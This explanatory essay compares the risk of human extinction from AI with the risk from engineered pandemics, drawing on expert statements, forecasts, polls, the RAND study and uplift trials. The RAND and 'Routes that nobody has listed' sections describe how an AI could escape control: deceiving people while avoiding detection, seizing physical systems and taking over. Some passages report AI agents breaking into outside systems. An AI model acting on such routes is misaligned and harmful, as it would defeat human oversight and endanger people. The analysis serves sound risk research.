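The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that called on the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should other large-scale risks, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Gates, Altman, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize.

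The signatories agreed only that all three risks deserve priority, although listing them together suggests that they are about equally bad. Somebody who thought a pandemic ten times likelier than an AI catastrophe could still have signed. The risks also differ in severity, since the statement names *extinction* from AI but pandemics of any size and any origin. The World Health Organization had declared the COVID-19 emergency over less than four weeks earlier, so most readers probably thought of a disease that had killed millions without ending civilisation. The wording was loose enough to attract hundreds of signatures, so the statement is good evidence that many experts take AI risk seriously, but poor evidence of how they would rank it.

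### The merger of AI and biology

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, worried about pandemics long before he worried publicly about AI. In a 2015 talk he said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus. In 2017 he told the Munich Security Conference that a pathogen, natural or released by a terrorist, could kill more than 30 million people within a year, and neither warning involved AI.

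In his January 2026 annual letter, Bill Gates warned that a non-government group could use open-source AI to design a biological weapon. He called this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). He was comparing two biological dangers, and the one he ranked higher involves both human malice and AI.

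Bill Gates's language grew stronger in September. Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cyberattacks early that year. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, Gates had once been an AI optimist but now called it "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". He warned in an interview with the NBC programme *Meet the Press* that AI could cause "a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause 'a billion deaths'*, also quotes him as saying "There's never been a weapon as powerful."

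A billion people is about 12% of humanity. Their deaths within five years would be a catastrophe by the 2022 tournament's definition, but far from extinction. The figure is also a hundred times the one Gates used in 2015. But "powerful enough" describes what AI could do, not how likely it is to do it, so the increase doesn't show that he thinks a disaster has become a hundred times more probable.

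Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, explains that Gates's December open letter to the incoming US Congress warns about people gaining abilities that only major nations used to have, not about machines turning on humanity. His September remarks alone might have suggested that he sided with Yudkowsky and Soares. He does not seem to have thought human misuse the only danger, since he told Reddit users in 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". But his main example in 2026 is people using AI to do biology, which some authors classify as an AI threat and others as a biotechnology threat, so both sides can quote him.

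Amodei separates the dangers more carefully. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January. Quartz lists its first four risks as AI acting autonomously, misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption. Biology is his main concern under misuse by individuals. He argues that people with the skill to cause mass death have rarely wanted to, partly because acquiring it takes years of disciplined study, and that AI could give the skill to people who would never have completed that study. Rees feared that education and cheap equipment would produce millions of capable people, whereas Amodei fears that attackers could rely on AI instead of becoming capable themselves.

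His emphasis has moved back and forth since. In September he warned about loss of control, saying that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In November he was again talking about biological weapons. Veiga's Associated Press article mentions both fears in one sentence, and its example of criminal misuse of AI is a disease that kills most of the world's population. Readers of such an article are likely to count that disease as a reason to fear AI, even though a person with a pathogen would cause it.

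### A bare probability

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. In his post, which Maxwell (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about superintelligence, which he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align.

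The BBC programme *Newsnight* put the figure to Hinton the next day. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes his answer: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. The routes he mentioned included cyberattacks and lethal viruses developed by AI.

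The number changed as it spread. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's "more than", but Maxwell's headline said 10%, and her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in his post. The News International reported that Hinton had told the BBC the chance was over 10%, directly above a quotation in which he says 10%. The report on Phoenix credited the figure to Coxon. These errors are small, but they all appeared within about two days, and readers who are given only a number have no reasoning to check it against.

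Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to putting any number on existential risk from AI in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger did present the figure as an opinion by writing "I personally think", but Gold is probably right that few listeners notice the difference. Forecasters disagree about how much such probabilities mean.

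Hinton uses his figures as a warning. In October he told *The Guardian* that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). A 10% risk per decade adds up to about 27% over three decades (1 − 0.9³), so his October range fits what he told the BBC only if most of the risk falls in the next ten years or so. The mismatch probably matters little to him, since he said he wasn't predicting anything and wanted only to convey that the danger was real and serious. He compared it to a car that nobody would enter if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

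Hubinger's figure for AI is fair to use when the question is whether to worry, but it doesn't help rank AI against engineered pandemics, because Hubinger gave no matching figure for them. A listener who concludes that AI is the greater threat has to assume a figure for pandemics, and will often assume it is zero.

### Huang's zero

Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry. In September he told CBS that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at 0%. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific but accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that only weeks earlier he had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

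Huang's zero and Hubinger's 10% cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, and his figure for those years may be lower because he fears systems that don't exist yet. Huang was closer to contradicting Coxon, who had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Coxon gave no probability, and even a small chance would make his sentence true.

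Huang's answer also covers only the end of the world, so a pandemic that killed a billion people would not refute it. It therefore does not imply that AI is safe until 2030, and it does not address AI-assisted bioterrorism. He presumably meant that the probability is too small to worry about, which is reasonable to argue, rather than literally zero, which would mean that no evidence could change his mind. But he criticised Hinton's figure for having no basis in science or research, and the same objection applies to his own.

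### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Altman has spoken about both dangers for more than a decade, and his emphasis has changed over that time. In February 2015 he thought an engineered virus was more likely than a hostile superintelligence but less likely to kill everyone. In a *New Yorker* profile the following year, he explained why he stored supplies for a disaster. He first said that, after some recent laboratory work, the chance of a lethal synthetic virus being released within twenty years had become "well, nonzero". He then named an AI that attacks people and nuclear war over scarce resources.

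In January 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman said in an interview that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", but that in the short term he was more worried about accidental misuse. In May he testified to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about those. Altman answered about jobs, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

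In July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference, he described three frightening possibilities. The first was that an enemy obtains superintelligence before others can defend themselves and uses it to design a biological weapon or attack the power grid. The second was loss of control, and the third was a gradual, accidental takeover by AI. In 2015 he had treated a biological attack and a hostile AI as rival dangers, but in this account both could result from the same technology.

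Altman's views on regulation have changed more than his fears. He wanted government oversight in 2015 and proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring official approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". In September 2026, when Amodei called for AI development to slow down, Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", as Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) reports. Musk backed the call too, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes* (2026).

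A critic could say that Altman favours regulation when it suits OpenAI, and the public record fits that explanation. It also fits the defence that the evidence had changed by 2026, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems that summer.

### The charge of self-interest

Some people who think AI executives exaggerate the danger suspect them of trying to impress investors, since a product that could end the world would seem very powerful. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also reads as a "positioning statement" by a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology his company is racing to sell, and noted that Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day. Others suspect executives of trying to shape regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with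 free, open-source AI, which strict rules would hurt most.

In a third version, Huang told CBS that the people issuing the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he didn't know what the reasons were. He also claimed that they wanted relief from existing laws. But the proposals that Hong attributes to Amodei, for independent safety evaluators and international cooperation, would mostly add obligations. Huang may have had competition law in mind, because rivals that agree to slow down could be breaking it.

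The investor theory doesn't easily explain the warnings that came before the investment, such as Altman's 2015 post, which he wrote before OpenAI existed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi criticises Amodei's essay but calls it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Warning of disaster is also an unusual way to attract investors. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, written after Anthropic's stock market flotation, Kennedy (2026) remarks that if it all goes wrong, the new investors can't say that Amodei didn't warn them. The regulatory theory is harder to dismiss, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most.

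Coxon denied the charge, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives tone down their language for the press and that he had heard them express fear in private. He resigned shortly before the flotation, when a marketing campaign would have needed him to stay. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Maxwell adds that more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July asking the US government for measures to slow the development of autonomous AI. A plan to flatter investors would be unlikely to include so many people, some of whom gave up their jobs.

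This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified. People who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job in AI safety, where they work with colleagues who agree, so their shared view counts for less than the same number of independent opinions. Hinton and other academics are outside the companies, but they have read the same arguments.

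Huang also has an interest, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. If self-interest were a reason to ignore a speaker, listeners would have to ignore both Amodei and Huang and judge only the arguments.

### What the public makes of it

Americans appear much more worried about AI in polls about AI alone than in polls that compare it with other threats. In April 2023, 46% of more than 20,000 American adults surveyed by YouGov said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

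These results are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about five dangers and still pick only one as the likeliest. But a campaigner who quotes the 46% and a sceptic who quotes the 4% will give very different impressions of American opinion. Both polls are more than three years old and came before the 2023 statement and the incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what Americans think now. Rethink Priorities listed pandemics in general, so its poll could not measure fear of *human misuse* of biology.

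Critics of extinction talk also worry that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. *Nature* made this complaint in a June 2023 editorial. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, then asked how worried they were about various effects of AI.

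Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. At least in the short run, greater concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another.

The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But reading a few headlines is different from living through months of coverage like that of September 2026. Participants also didn't have to divide limited time or money between the dangers. A minister does, and may neglect one danger because of another even if voters don't. The experiments didn't test whether talk of AI extinction makes people worry less about engineered pandemics, the trade-off that matters most to anyone ranking the two.

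## Whether either danger could end civilisation or kill everyone

AI researchers often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why it matters so much whether a catastrophe kills everyone by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Among people alive today, the second would kill about 8.1 billion and the third about 82 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the second and third was greater, because extinction also prevents every later generation. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden challenge this view,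 arguing that preventing some smaller shocks to the population can be just as valuable as preventing extinction.

How much greater the loss is also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), assume a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), objects that such calculations ignore background risk, meaning the other things that might end humanity anyway. If those risks add up to 1% a century, humanity can expect about 10,000 more years, and preventing one extinction saves only 1/160 as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

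Even people who ignore future generations need to know how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone, because that can change which danger ranks higher. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. These ratios are rough, partly because the figures for pathogens come from a separate survey, but they suggest that the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a pandemic to kill everyone.

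### What history shows about collapse

The Black Death killed between 25% and 50% of the people in the regions it reached, according to a passage from Ord's book quoted in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023). Ord points out that civilisation there faltered but recovered, without a continent-wide collapse. An earlier plague, in the sixth century, may have killed 25 million people, more than a tenth of humanity at the time. Ord concludes that civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate even if it were global.

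That is reasonable, but Rees's point that modern societies are more fragile than medieval ones still applies. Medieval Europe is evidence that people can recover from such losses, but it is weaker evidence that a modern society would keep functioning during them.

Some peoples in the Americas lost far more after 1492. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates by the ethnohistorians Snow and Lanphear that, in what is now the north-eastern United States, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. These figures are not an average for the continent, and they depend on uncertain estimates of the populations before Europeans arrived.

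Communities descended from these peoples still exist, so even these losses did not lead to extinction. No one can know whether their societies could have recovered on their own, because colonists were taking their land at the same time. After a global pandemic, survivors would not face colonists from outside, but no unaffected region could send help either.

The diseases were so deadly in the Americas partly because nobody there had been exposed to them before. According to Williams, forecasters in the 2022 tournament pointed out that travel has since spread existing diseases almost everywhere, so losses on that scale would now require a new pathogen.

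If a new disease killed 98% of people worldwide, about 160 million would survive. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs a large biosecurity grant programme, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that civilisation is like riding a bicycle because it needs momentum, and that it would be very hard to rebuild after a complete collapse. No society has ever had to rebuild modern industry after losses on that scale, so we can't use history to check whether he is right.

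### Why a disease would probably leave survivors

A disease that infected everyone on earth and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. A few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. The population would fall below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, only if fewer than one person in 1.6 million survived.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain that, to kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, kill people with rare genetic resistance, and get past detection and treatment. The deadlier the disease, the harder people would try to avoid one another. Natural selection may also limit how deadly a germ becomes. Most recorded extinctions caused by disease were among amphibians, and the only known case in a mammal is a species of rat on Christmas Island.

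The age of our own species is further evidence. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about two in a billion. At 0.1% a century it would be about 14%, which is low but not impossible. Ord rules out a natural risk above 0.1% a century, but he also relies on the survival of similar species.

This evidence is much less informative about a designed pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that no existing disease combines the worst levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment, but that each occurs in some disease. Natural evolution would be unlikely to combine them, while biotechnology might. That is a reason not to treat natural limits as permanent, but it doesn't establish that one organism could have all these properties at once, because improving one may weaken another. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert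 who judged that the Soviet programme, despite all its scientists, never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

Snyder-Beattie has become more doubtful about direct extinction, writing in his later essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I* that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly. If a disease spreads only between people, some can survive by keeping their distance. He treats mirror bacteria as a possible exception because they might persist in soil and dust, but he now thinks existing respirators and air filters could protect a household even from those. It is less clear whether enough people would have this equipment to keep society running.

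Attacks on crops worry him less. He cites a colleague's finding that if every crop disappeared at once, industry could still make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive.

He thinks most of the existential risk from biology is indirect. A pandemic might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or an AI might use biological weapons as part of an attempt to take over. If he is right, a comparison between AI and human misuse should count part of what experts call biological risk as AI risk.

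### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates

In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons or dangerous research would cause human extinction. They called the results rough guesses, useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Method | Chance of extinction | How they got from mass death to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference | 2% by 2100 | Participants' own judgement |
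| Risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% per century | Assumed that 1 pandemic in 10,000 would lead to it |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% per century | Assumed that 1 in 10 events with over 5 billion deaths would lead to it |

The survey measured the right thing directly, but it was informal, and nobody had tested whether the participants were any good at forecasting.

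For the second method, they started from a risk assessment commissioned by the US government, which put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse.

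The extrapolation uses a *power law*, a pattern in which events become rarer at a steady rate as they grow larger. For terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The share of attacks that kill more than *x* people is then roughly

P(deaths > *x*) = *x*^−0.5.

By this estimate, about one attack in 70,000 would kill at least five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack that large would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million each year. A similar calculation for wars gave about 0.5 in a million.

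The largest attacks in the record caused a few thousand casualties, so this method extends the pattern to attacks about a million times larger than any observed, and the pattern may not hold at that scale. Huge attacks could be more common than it implies, because a contagious disease can keep spreading, while a bomb or a gas attack affects people near it. They could also be rarer, because the last survivors would be hard to reach.

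Neither calculation provides evidence about how likely mass death is to lead to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", though they meant it to be very cautious. Changing it to one in 1,000 would make the risk ten times higher. They have more information about how often disasters start than about how they would end, and most disputes about extinction are about the latter.

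### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad thinks that many researchers exaggerate the risk. He mainly criticises effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much of the work on extinction. Several of its leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. Thorstad points out that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude lower, and argues that the pair offer little credible support even for these lower estimates. Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is more than 200 times their highest estimate based on past attacks and wars.

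Thorstad also finds that Ord's case for that number consists mostly of familiar facts about laboratory accidents, the Soviet programme and cheaper biotechnology. These show that a serious pandemic could happen, but not that one in thirty is a reasonable chance of permanent catastrophe. He notes that the US government's risk assessment, about a thousand pages long, modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord says that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Thorstad denies this, and he is strictly right, since the cult meant to spare its own members.

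Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of Ord's number, but less so as evidence that the true risk is tiny. The government assessment covered a particular kind of research and was not meant to estimate the worst that a future weapon could do, so we can infer little from the fact that it doesn't mention extinction. Thorstad also appeals to a sceptical consensus among experts, but we can't tell how common that scepticism is from the handful of studies he cites. A commenter on his post added that nobody today could have evidence about the dangers of amateur biology in 2085.

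Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar point in 2017. Their calculations used historical data, so they left out what the two considered the main source of future risk, that technology might make advanced weapons much easier to build. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. Such a catastrophe might not cause extinction, but the figure is still far above the ones he and Millett calculated. His concern must therefore rest mostly on his judgement about future technology, which is the part of the case that Thorstad wants somebody to spell out.

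### RAND's three routes for AI

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster that left a viable population. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

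They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer thinks it is probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility".

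The climate scenario came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if anyone could produce that much without being stopped. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Their clearest example of a way to kill everyone is therefore something people might do without AI.

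Vermeer concludes that in all three scenarios, the AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded or deceived people while avoiding detection, and kept operating without human help. He considers it plausible that somebody could build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The last requirement would be especially hard to meet. A pandemic would kill the people who run power stations and repair data centres, and the AI would probably stop working before it had killed the survivors. AI agents have broken into outside computer systems since the study came out, but no known system can keep its own hardware running without people. Until one can, an AI that valued its own survival would have a strong reason not to kill everyone.

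Because one of the three scenarios is biological, the study also helps compare AI with human misuse of biotechnology. A pathogen would meet the same obstacles whoever released it. A human group would have to find the last survivors while avoiding infection. An AI cannot catch a disease, so if it controlled enough robots it could continue the attack for years. This supports the view that AI could be deadlier, but only if it were much more capable than any system today.

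Vermeer's team also recognised that studying each method separately could underestimate the risk of extinction. An attacker might combine methods, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Routes that nobody has listed

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. The RAND team were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they were. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a comparison to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a computer program without knowing which moves it will play.

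The objection is right that ruling out three methods would not rule out extinction. The study also left out MIRI's scenario, in which people die as a side effect of industrial growth. That scenario casts doubt on Vermeer's claim that the AI would have to aim to cause extinction.

But we can't infer how likely extinction is from the possibility of an unknown method. We can be confident about the result in chess because we have seen programs and people play thousands of games under the same known rules, but nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. One reader replied to the Observatory that even a very capable AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed. If nobody has to describe the method, it is hard to see what evidence could ever count against the danger.

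The Observatory argues that an AI could instead take control first and then cause extinction by any means and at any speed, so it would not have to kill everyone directly. Conquerors rarely kill most of the people they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate the news or pay people to work for it.

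Rotterdam is good evidence that a small amount of force can sometimes defeat a much larger population. But most of the Dutch could expect to survive the German occupation, and people who believed that surrender meant death would have far more reason to keep fighting. The occupation ended after five years because allies outside the country defeated Germany, and humanity would have no such allies against an AI that controlled the whole world.

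Even if an AI took complete control, human extinction would not be certain. Like Ord, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI would hunt down every survivor, because it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. Others answered that it might use up the resources those people need, or that rival AI systems might kill them while fighting each other.

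## Whether AI makes a biological attack much easier

In one of the RAND team's scenarios, an AI used pathogens to try to kill everyone. A nearer-term worry is that a person who wants to start an epidemic could get help from an AI system. If AI made such an attack much easier, people who fear biotechnology most and people who fear AI most would both have a stronger case. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more a person can do with AI than with other sources. An AI system that correctly answers a dangerous question provides little uplift if a search engine would have found the same answer.

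### Knowing and doing

Someone can understand an experiment well enough to write out every step and still be unable to do it. Such a person lacks *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words.

AI systems have quickly become better at answering technical questions about biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and academic researchers tested whether such models help untrained people. Novices with AI did better on written biosecurity problems than novices with only the internet, and on several tests they beat trained experts. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with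 AI were still wrong about five times in six. The novices also worked only on computers, so the study could not measure what they could do in a laboratory.

How much the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work protects against misuse is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people overestimate this barrier because they lump easy and hard skills together. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these, they cite the more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities award each year.

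However, those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, and their numbers don't show that basic skills are enough to make a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and still failed. But Jia and colleagues are right that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things, and AI could help with some much more than others.

### The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%

The best-known attempt to quantify the danger is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. They then asked how that likelihood would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached various abilities by early 2026.

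The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, and several other AI abilities raised it by a similar amount. The general forecasters gave similar answers. Over a decade, a constant yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

Most of the experts expected AI to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues then ran the virology test with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also gained a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

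Taken literally, these answers mean that the experts should now put the risk at 1.5% a year. But an expert who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 had to imagine it passing by early 2026, and may have pictured AI advancing much faster at everything. Part of the increase could therefore reflect that faster progress rather than the test itself. Now that a model has passed, people can see how much else it can do instead of having to imagine it.

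The surveyed experts also estimated how much two protective measures would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if both measures were in place. The first would have AI companies keep their most advanced models under their own control and guard them against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Neither is fully in place, since some developers publish capable models for anyone to download and modify, and the United States still relied on voluntary DNA screening in spring 2026.

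A catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament defined it, would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000. A fivefold increase in the risk of such an epidemic doesn't imply a fivefold increase in the risk to civilisation. AI might help many more people cause a limited outbreak without helping anyone make a pathogen that could end civilisation, and the reverse is also possible.

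### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

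The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. They received no biology training beyond laboratory safety, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had involved ten people or fewer.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or making them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

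The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their finding of "no significant difference" is therefore much weaker than a finding that AI has no effect.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times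 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the distinction between knowing and doing, since a video can show what a technique looks like when done properly.

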